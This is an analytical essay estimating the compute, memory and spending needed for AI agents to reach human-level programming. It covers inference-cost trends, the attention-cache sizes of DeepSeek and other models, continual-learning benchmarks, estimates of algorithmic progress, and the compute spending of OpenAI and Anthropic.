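More spending also doesn't prove more value. OpenAI reports that its researchers are running a record number of experiments, but its supply of compute has also grown.

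### Old abilities get cheaper while new ones stay expensive

The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Ruiloba Portilla (2026) in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He also calculated the cost of running a widely used collection of benchmarks, accounting for the number of tokens each model needs, and found a median fall of 73-fold a year.

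These rates are very uncertain. When Ruiloba Portilla gave more weight to the better-measured trends, he got a fall in cost of about 32,000-fold a year, which dropped to 27-fold when he removed one outlying score level. If long coding jobs also became 27 times cheaper each year, the $251 gotree run would cost about $9 after one year. At the slowest rate, ninefold, it would cost $28.

Companies' best models don't get cheaper in the same way. The Decoder reports that on the same MirrorCode tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. Companies improve their best models partly by letting them use more compute, and customers pay for that compute to get the newest abilities. Cheaper models usually match those abilities later.

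Ord worries that this could make the time-horizon trend misleading. If agents can do tasks three times as long each year and their costs also triple, they stay equally competitive with people. But if costs grow faster than the horizon, part of the apparent progress comes from higher spending, and the newest agents may be too expensive to use.

Redwood Research answers that costs have risen because the tasks are longer. By its figures, an agent costs roughly 3% as much as a person doing the same task, and that ratio has not increased as the models have improved. At that ratio, a task that takes a person a working week and costs $6,000 in wages would cost $180 with an agent, and a task that takes a working year would cost $9,000 instead of $300,000. If the ratio holds, companies will be able to afford to use models for much longer tasks as soon as the models can do them.

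Redwood Research's argument is more convincing for tasks that a computer can score. The 3% figure means that costs could grow thirtyfold relative to wages before an agent costs as much as a person. That figure is less reassuring for tasks with no natural end, because on the speedrun the agents became more expensive than people once spending reached a few thousand dollars.

### Trading training compute for run-time compute

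A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by using more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla measured how many more on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To answer 70% correctly, the best models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the models trained with more. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more run-time compute, but the ratio of the token counts is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in compute is probably even smaller, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses fewer operations per token.

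Whether a company should spend more on training or on run time depends on how much it runs its model. Training with ten times as much compute adds nine times the original training bill, while using 14 times as many tokens adds 13 times the run-time bill. The two cost the same when the original run-time bill is about two-thirds of the training bill. A laboratory that needs one difficult program should therefore spend more on run time, while a company whose model serves millions of people should spend more on training. Heffernan estimates that inference already uses more compute than everything else combined.

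Extra tokens seem to be a worse substitute for training compute on hard programming tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. He suggests that extra tokens are enough for a smaller model when the problems are fairly easy, but that harder problems need abilities it lacks.

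He also found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens for models from every period, although that number was usually higher for newer models. METR saw the same pattern on the speedrun, where Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 leveled off early while the newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Better training therefore lets a model make good use of more run-time compute.

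On science questions, 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude of run-time compute substituted for one order of magnitude of training compute. If the same trade-off held for programming, a hundredfold increase in run-time compute would substitute for 1.4 to 1.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. With the elasticity of 0.454, a 40-hour horizon would become about 180 to 240 hours, or four to six working weeks. This rough estimate is probably optimistic, because the best agents already use a lot of run-time compute and some would plateau before using a hundred times more.

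## How much memory a programming system needs

Extra compute is of little use to an agent that can't hold the information it needs. A programming system needs memory for three things: the model's parameters, also called weights; the current task, including the code it has opened and its own reasoning; and the code base and its history, which a human engineer remembers from one month to the next. Today's models have no built-in equivalent of that long-term memory, because their weights normally stop changing before customers use them.

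### Why the memory has to be fast

For each token a model writes, the chip must read the weights involved and the stored results for the earlier text. AI chips keep both in high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of this memory, while the newer B300 has 288 GB and can read about 8 TB a second.

Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a 33-billion-parameter coding model from October 2026. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 66 GB. A B300 can read them about 120 times a second, so one agent could write at most about 120 tokens a second. If the weights were on a solid-state drive that reads 10 GB a second, each token would take almost seven seconds.

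Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). This reduces how much data the chips read for each token but not how much they store, since the next token may need different parameters.

Some weights can be stored in slower memory if the system can identify early enough which ones it will need. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables. The last few tokens of text determine which entries it needs, so the system can fetch them from ordinary memory in advance.

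### The attention cache

A model stores a "key" and a "value" for every token it has read. When it writes a new token, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and takes information from their values. This store is the attention cache, and in the standard design its size is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values. Layers are the successive stages of processing, heads are separate sets of keys and values within a layer, and head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

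The 33-billion-parameter coding model has 52 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and stores each number in two bytes. Its key-value cache therefore takes up 2 × 52 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 212,992 bytes per token. A full context of 524,288 tokens takes up 112 GB, more than the model's weights. A B300 has room for the weights and one full context, but not quite for two. The chip also has to read the cache for every new token, which at full context lowers the maximum speed from about 120 tokens a second to 45.

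Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 126 layers and needs about 0.52 MB of memory per token. A million tokens would take 516 GB, although the model accepts only 128,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and would need 250 GB for a million tokens with standard attention. DeepSeek reports that its compressed attention needs about 2% of that, or 5 GB.

The saving determines how many agents a company can run. A server with eight B300 chips has 2.3 TB of fast memory. V4-Pro stores most of its weights in half a byte each, so they take up a little under 1 TB. The rest could hold five contexts of a million tokens each with standard attention, or about 280 with compressed attention.

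V4.1-Flash compresses the cache much further. Its layers share four sets of stored results, and three of those sets combine every two tokens into one entry. That averages 2.5 entries of 640 numbers each, or 1,600 numbers per token. At half a byte each, these take up 800 bytes, and scaling factors bring the total to 890. A standard 40-layer model with the same heads as the coding model would store about 82,000 numbers per token.

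This is 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model needed (2.6 orders of magnitude). By comparison, the memory on one Nvidia chip grew only 3.6-fold from the H100 to the B300. DeepSeek reports better overall performance than its previous Flash model, but the company ran the tests itself.

### How much text the work involves

A line of code is roughly ten tokens, so a code base of 500,000 lines, the size in Lifland and Jurkovic's second step, is about five million tokens. A programmer who read 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would read about three million tokens in a month of 21 working days. Few people read that steadily, but an agent's record of a month's work could be longer, because it includes every test result and file listing.

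| Text to hold | Tokens | Cache at Llama 3.1 405B's rate | At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate | At V4.1-Flash's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program of 16,000 lines (gotree) | 160,000 | 83 GB | 0.8 GB | 0.14 GB |
| Month of a programmer's reading | 3 million | 1.5 TB | 15 GB | 2.7 GB |
| Code base of 500,000 lines | 5 million | 2.6 TB | 25 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Linux kernel, about 40 million lines | 400 million | 206 TB | 2 TB | 360 GB |

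The leading open models accept about a million tokens, so only the first row fits in their context windows. But the memory for a fairly large code base would now take up a small part of one chip. Even the Linux kernel would fit on two chips at V4.1-Flash's rate, not counting the chips that hold the weights. Although memory chips are in short supply, human-level programming doesn't seem to need orders of magnitude more memory per agent than companies can already provide.

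### Whether models use long contexts well

A model can accept a million tokens and still miss important information in them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the longest context at which a model still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a given kind of work. It cites a 2025 test of nine models on long code, in which performance dropped substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although the models' context windows ranged from 128,000 to a million. The models were worst at understanding how parts of the code relate to each other, which an engineer has to understand before changing a large system.

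One explanation is that irrelevant text interferes. *RepoReasoner* (2026) tested how well models predict a program's output when given 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of code. The longer context raised one small Qwen model's score from 36.0% to 40.3%, but lowered the score of its coding-specialized version from 40.4% to 37.8%. Irrelevant text is probably not the whole explanation, because *CORVUS* (2026) cites evidence that longer inputs can hurt performance even when a model retrieves the right information perfectly.

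Newer models do much better, at least on text. DeepSeek tested three models from early 2026 on MRCR and CorpusQA with a million tokens of input. MRCR measures whether a model can find a particular passage. DeepSeek considers CorpusQA closer to real use.

| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

V4-Pro's retrieval was stable up to about 128,000 tokens and then declined. When it answered without reasoning first, it scored only 44.7 on MRCR and 35.6 on CorpusQA, so the ability to use a long context depends partly on run-time compute.

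Neither test measures whether a model can keep a software project consistent. NL2Repo comes closer, because an agent has to build a complete code base from a written description. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 75.3 on NL2Repo and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 56.8, although both score about 96 on SWE-bench Verified, where the issues are isolated. Larger projects evidently require something that isolated fixes don't, but we can't tell from these scores how much of it is memory.

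### Search, summaries and notes

Agents, like programmers, don't have to memorize a code base. An agent can search for a function's name, open the files that mention it and ignore the rest. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) gives two reasons to prefer this to training a model on the code: the model would be out of date after the next change, and models recall facts from their weights less reliably than they read them from the context. Search works less well when it isn't clear what to look for, as when the code has an undocumented dependence on another team's system.

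When a long task fills the context window, many agents replace the earlier history with a summary. Summaries can also carry experience from one task to the next. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) found that accurate summaries and retrieval of past work significantly improved agents' success at related tasks and reduced running time and token costs. An inaccurate summary could do the opposite, since the agent may never return to the original.

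Developers also leave notes for agents in files, often named AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that these files did not improve agents' performance and raised costs, because agents tended to follow the extra instructions. The length of the file made no clear difference. The notes probably failed to help because they repeated existing documentation, which the researchers checked by deleting the documentation and testing the agents again. Notes may help most on poorly documented code, which would explain why some programmers find them useful.

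### Learning on the job

An engineer who has worked on a system for six months should be better at it than on the first day. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems also improve with experience. Each AI system does a series of related jobs in one of six fields, including software engineering. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. It can save effort on later questions by remembering what the labels mean, but halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

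The researchers ran each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start for every job. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

The best result, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the context window. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad it maintained itself. A dedicated memory system called ACE gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system. Models often did not correct early mistakes, even after feedback revealed them.

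These models are from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may learn better. There is little other evidence. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built to improve themselves, found that researchers mostly evaluate them on ordinary coding benchmarks, which were not designed to measure how an agent changes.

The alternative is to keep updating the weights. This takes little computing. Training V4-Pro on five million tokens of code takes about 6 × 49 billion × 5 million, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in 25 minutes. Memory is a bigger requirement. Conventional training needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 26 TB for this model, which would fill 11 of the eight-chip servers. Each employer would also need its own copy of the weights, whereas thousands of customers can now share one. Training a small add-on to the model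 would avoid most of this extra memory, but it would not ensure that the model learned the right things from its experience or kept its older skills.

### Is lasting memory the main thing missing?

The best argument that a programming system needs memory is how much familiarity helps people. Naam accepts that experts may have a tenfold advantage. If experience helped an agent that much, its time horizon on its employer's code might become ten times as long. At an elasticity of 0.454, getting the same improvement through training would take 2.2 orders of magnitude more effective compute. This is an upper estimate, because experts are also faster for reasons other than remembering the code.

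The argument for larger contexts and better notes is that they have worked so far. Agents reached a horizon of about a working week without updating their weights between tasks. On Continual Learning Bench, keeping the whole history beat the memory systems designed to replace it. A month of reading is about three times as long as the largest context windows of today's open models, and holding that much text takes far less memory than it used to. A verbatim record may not be necessary if Byrnes is right that everything in a human cortex fits in about 100 GB.

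Larger context windows will probably provide enough storage, but storage doesn't seem to be the main problem. The best system in Asawa and colleagues' tests had its history available and still captured only a quarter of the possible gain. Agents also can't remember what they never found out, such as the unwritten habits of a company's engineers. They would have to notice what they don't know, ask someone, and revise any earlier conclusion that the answer contradicts.

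Companies could train models to do this by rewarding them for improving over a long series of related jobs. That would increase H in Cotra's formula. If feedback came after 40 jobs instead of one, each training example would take about 40 times as much computing power.

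## How better algorithms reduce the compute needed

Training models on long series of jobs would raise the compute needed for skilled programming, but better methods have been lowering it for years. Researchers measure this reduction by comparing how much training compute models from different years needed to reach the same score. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI estimated how much compute the older GPT models would have needed to match that score, which implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of two to five each year.

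Such savings compound. Suppose a programming ability would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods, and methods improve g-fold a year. After n years it takes

10³⁰ / gⁿ FLOP

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, five years of progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 243, to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or eight times what Grok 4 took to train. If they become ten times as efficient each year, the requirement falls to 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what GPT-4 took. The two results differ by a factor of about 400, much more than the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

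### Four estimates of the yearly saving

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023, when the compute needed for a given result fell about 22,000-fold. With updated data, the 95% interval for the yearly rate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The paper assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any one time, but companies with the most compute often have the best methods too, so it is hard to tell whether compute or methods raised a model's score. Ho accepts that this could make the estimate far too high or too low.

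Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and related it to training compute:

score = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much the score gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of

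exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold saving a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold saving. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Their full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The 3.5-fold rate that Whitfill and colleagues derived from METR's time horizons has a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. This estimate is the most relevant to programming because METR's tasks mostly involve software. It also counts improvements made after pretraining, but it is only as reliable as the elasticity used to derive it.

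The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) grouped models released from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score, he tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach it. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 30,000 per year, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of about 60. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

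Single models can distort this method. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year. One reader suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained most of Scher's result. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

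The table applies each rate to the requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP.

| Estimate | Saving per year | Range | Requirement after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper led by Ho | 3× | 1.5–64× | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Scher, median | 16× | 2–200× (overall view) | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 2–200× (overall view) | 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |

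The last figure is less than 1/200 of the compute GPT-3 took, so extending the 60-fold rate over five years would be a mistake. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed for a score falls once some model has reached it. Developers who are catching up to that model know the score is possible, and they can often learn from how the model achieved it.

Some gains also get counted twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that this figure includes work that only keeps larger clusters running efficiently. For example, a company might buy more chips, find that it can use only 40% of their capacity instead of the previous 60%, and write better software to get back to 60%. An engineer could fairly call that a 1.5-fold improvement. But an outsider who estimates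 training compute from the number of chips and a typical 60% utilization has already counted that gain as compute.

### Better data and copied models

In its 2026 essay, Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms explain savings this large. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would use compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, yet the two models' designs are not very different. Epoch AI suggests that much of the saving comes from better training data.

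Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the compute saved by better data with the compute saved by better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public data set and one published recipe for building and training a model. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 data set contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 data set draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select the most useful pages.

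The two savings combined are smaller than their product. When Patel and Han changed both together, the saving was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate savings gives 44-fold. Multiplying the published gains of individual methods can therefore give far too high a total.

Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's training compute, and the balance may differ for frontier models. A small model can store little of what it learns, so poor data hurts it more than a large one. Patel and Han also warn that quite different data would probably raise scores on coding benchmarks. The 12-fold figure is good evidence that data matters, but I would not use it to estimate savings in programming.

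Byrnes reached a similar conclusion from one very cheap model. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, which is roughly 600 times cheaper. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuning) × 8 (better data) = 600

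Excluding hardware improvements, better methods and data reduced the compute needed about 100-fold in seven years, or a little under twofold a year. The breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. He thinks core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

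Distillation also saves training compute, by training a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. If a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a strong model and 3 × 10²⁴ to distill it into a smaller one, the smaller model seems more than thirty times as efficient to train, but making it also required the first training run.

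But distillation and better data do not fully explain the estimates. Ho and colleagues left out models known to be distilled and still estimated a sixfold improvement a year. New algorithms may also matter more now than a few years ago. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) points to reinforcement learning and to larger changes in model design, such as DeepSeek's more compact attention.

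### Savings that grow with scale

Measured progress can also come from using old ideas in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares small Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's training compute to reach a modest level of text prediction, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better level. The researchers also removed most of the smaller improvements made to Transformers since 2017, and found that these improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tested.

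Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, and added published estimates for some methods they hadn't tested. The total saving since 2012 came to 3,360-fold:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| Everything else | 2.6× |

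The first two factors grow with the size of the run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

Measured algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose a company switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made its training runs larger. The factor by which its models reduce compute relative to an LSTM would grow every year, so the usual methods would record steady algorithmic progress, even though the company's methods had not improved since its 2018 Transformer.

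A developer with little compute therefore gets much less from the same published ideas than a large company does. It may also miss a good idea, because an advantage that appears at 10²⁵ FLOP can be too small to see at 10¹⁹. Large companies would also lose part of the yearly saving if they stopped increasing their training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would still add about 0.3 to the capability score each year with no growth in compute, compared with 0.55 a year in total. If much of the measured saving depends on scale, 0.3 is too high.

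The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The LSTM trend covers runs below about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend it by five orders of magnitude. They also did not run experiments on data or study reinforcement learning, which seems to be the source of much of the recent progress in programming. A small developer can still benefit from better public data and from copying stronger models. In an example from Scher, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute, a saving of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model costs more to run because it writes many more tokens per answer.

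### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after an unusually large pretraining run. Many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and it added to doubts about whether larger runs were still worthwhile. GPT-5, released that August, was clearly more capable than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI thinks it probably took less compute to train.

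On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. With GPT-4.5's methods, closing that gap would take an increase in training compute of

exp((2.65 − 2.09) / 0.168) ≈ 28 times

The answer is between 16 and about 100 if k comes from a single Llama family instead of the average. Their formula for converting scores into time horizons gives about 23 minutes for GPT-4.5 and three hours for GPT-5, and the GPT-5 estimate is somewhat above METR's measurement.

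Much of this gain probably comes from teaching the model to reason before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning improved early reasoning models' scores on science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have. If the same factor applied here, the other improvements would account for a factor of about three. But reasoning uses more compute at run time, so OpenAI moved some of the compute from training to use.

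GPT-5 shows that a company can make a much better programming model without a larger training run, but large runs may still be needed because large models can produce training data for later ones. Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled GPT-4.5 into o3, a reasoning model released between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If GPT-5 benefited in a similar way, its training compute should include some of GPT-4.5's.

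### Catching up and getting there first

The speed of catching up determines how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. If a developer has only 1/R of the leader's compute and the compute needed for a given ability falls g-fold a year, then

lag in years = log R / log g

If better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about two years behind. The gap would be about nine months at a factor of 20 and less than seven months at a factor of 60. DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's o1 within months while using less compute, which fits the faster rates better. In 2026, its open V4-Pro model also scored between two leading closed models on the long-context tests described earlier.

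Neither comparison shows that a cheap model can do a long programming job. The nearest evidence is about prices. In another study, which Scher cites, Gundlach and co-authors found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on benchmarks that included software engineering. When they looked only at open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, better methods accounted for about a threefold fall each year. Newer models may also do well partly because developers trained them with these benchmarks in mind, so an open model that matches last year's best score could do worse than last year's best model on an unfamiliar code base.

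DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on Scher's chosen index in September 2025. Scher predicted that by the end of September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentyfold saving. A critic of his method for measuring progress predicted a similar fall, to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about thirteenfold.

When no model has reached an ability, developers have no stronger model to copy, and they don't know which data or training tasks will work. A company trying to build the first automated coder should therefore plan on a reduction closer to the three- to tenfold range, and even that may require its training runs to keep growing. A competitor that can wait a year after someone else succeeds might need only a twentieth of the compute.

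## How much compute money can buy, and how quickly

A company that wants to be first can't wait for cheaper methods, so it has to buy more hardware. Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) that several companies could already afford far more computing power than anyone was using. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending roughly $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. Any of them could have paid $1 billion or more for a run a hundred times the size of GPT-3's. Jones called this an overhang because the means to build a much more powerful system existed before anyone decided to use them. He expected projects of that size within months.

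Training runs much larger than GPT-3's took years to arrive. GPT-4, with about 70 times GPT-3's training compute, came out in March 2023. Jones had listed hardware supply as a possible obstacle, because GPT-3's chips cost about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales and a run a hundred times larger would have used a whole quarter's supply. A reader of the post saw a different obstacle, arguing that Google's laboratories had the money but did not think that simply making models larger would work.

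Jones was more accurate about price. He guessed that a model a thousand times the size of GPT-3 would cost about $1 billion. Grok 4 took about 1,700 times GPT-3's training compute, and that much compute costs about $700 million at the rental price calculated below.

### From dollars to FLOP

The amount of training compute that a dollar buys depends on the speed of the chip, its hourly price and its utilization, which is the share of its top speed that goes into useful work:

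FLOP per dollar = speed × utilization × 3,600 / price per hour

Utilization is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilization and $2 an hour, a dollar buys

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 / 2 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

and a billion dollars buys about 7 × 10²⁶.

Two dollars per H100-hour is a realistic price for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, while its supply grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million. If the supply grew by a constant percentage each month, it averaged about 900,000 H100s, and the price was about $2.03 per H100-hour. Rental prices then rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. At $2.60 an hour, a billion dollars buys 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than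 Grok 4's training took.

A buyer in a hurry may pay more. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent the Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Counting only Colossus 1, that would be $5.70 per H100-hour, but the true price is lower because the deal also includes an undisclosed part of Colossus 2.

### Renting, building and paying for one run

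Owners pay much less than renters for each operation, but they pay most of the cost upfront. Epoch AI estimates that a data center with one gigawatt of Nvidia GB200 servers costs $38 billion to build and equip. Each chip in these servers is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Spreading the $38 billion over the life of the buildings and servers, and adding running costs and a return for investors, gives a cost of about $8.5 billion a year.

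A gigawatt supplies roughly 550,000 of these chips, so each costs its owner about $1.76 an hour. The formula then gives

2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 / 1.76 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar

which is almost three times as much as a renter gets at $2 per H100-hour. The result depends on how long the servers stay useful. If they last three years, the yearly cost rises to $13 billion and a dollar buys 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If they last seven, the cost falls to $7 billion and a dollar buys 2.5 × 10¹⁸.

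Suppose the owner uses the whole data center for 100 days to train one model. The chips perform about 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost ten times Grok 4's total. This one run has at least three prices:

| What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Building and equipping the data center | $38 billion |
| Renting equal capacity for 100 days, at $2 to $2.60 per H100-hour | $6.6–8.6 billion |
| 100 days of the owner's yearly cost | $2.3 billion |

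The lowest price applies only if the owner has other uses for the data center during the rest of its life. None of the three prices includes researchers' pay, failed runs or the experiments before a large run.

The same assumptions give the hardware needed for larger runs, again in 100 days and with today's chips:

| Training compute | Power for the servers | Cost to build | 100 days of the owner's cost |
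|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × Grok 4 | 1 GW | $40 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 100 × Grok 4 | 10.5 GW | $400 billion | $24 billion |
| 1,000 × Grok 4 | 105 GW | $4 trillion | $240 billion |
| 1,000,000 × Grok 4 | 105,000 GW | $4,000 trillion | $240 trillion |

A hundredfold increase in compute is very expensive but conceivable. A millionfold increase would need about thirty times the world's average electricity output, so no budget could buy it. Waiting for better chips doesn't help much at that scale. Compute per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and at that rate a thousandfold improvement takes 25 years. Part of the past gain also came from using less precise numbers, which chips can process faster, and there is little room left to reduce precision further. If human-level programming needs six more orders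 of magnitude of effective compute, most of them will have to come from better methods.

### What companies are spending

In April 2026, the largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI capital expenditure that year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). At $38 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for about 18 gigawatts. The real amount is smaller because some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for later years and to maintaining existing systems.

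Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. Jones had doubted that markets could raise $1 trillion to train a single model. They are now raising about that much every year, but for the whole industry and mostly for other uses.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. At $2 to $2.60 per H100-hour, this buys 2.8 to 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. OpenAI therefore could not have trained a model with 100 times Grok 4's compute in 2026, even if it had stopped serving customers and running experiments. A run of that size becomes physically possible if OpenAI reaches the "low double-digit" number of gigawatts it plans to have in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025.

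Anthropic's figures are more detailed, because the company published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down its compute and infrastructure bill:

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
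| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

At least two-thirds of the money went to making better models and to Anthropic's own use of them. Heffernan estimates nearly the reverse for the industry, with inference taking two-thirds of all compute. The two figures are not quite comparable, because inference also includes running models during reinforcement learning and for a laboratory's own staff. Anthropic says it never had enough compute to meet customers' demand, which also limited how much it spent on serving them.

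The $5.93 billion sets a rough ceiling on the size of Anthropic's training runs. Spent entirely on one run at the rental prices above, it would have bought 3.3 to 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about seven to nine times Grok 4's total. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has since risen to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, and that it is growing about fourfold a year.

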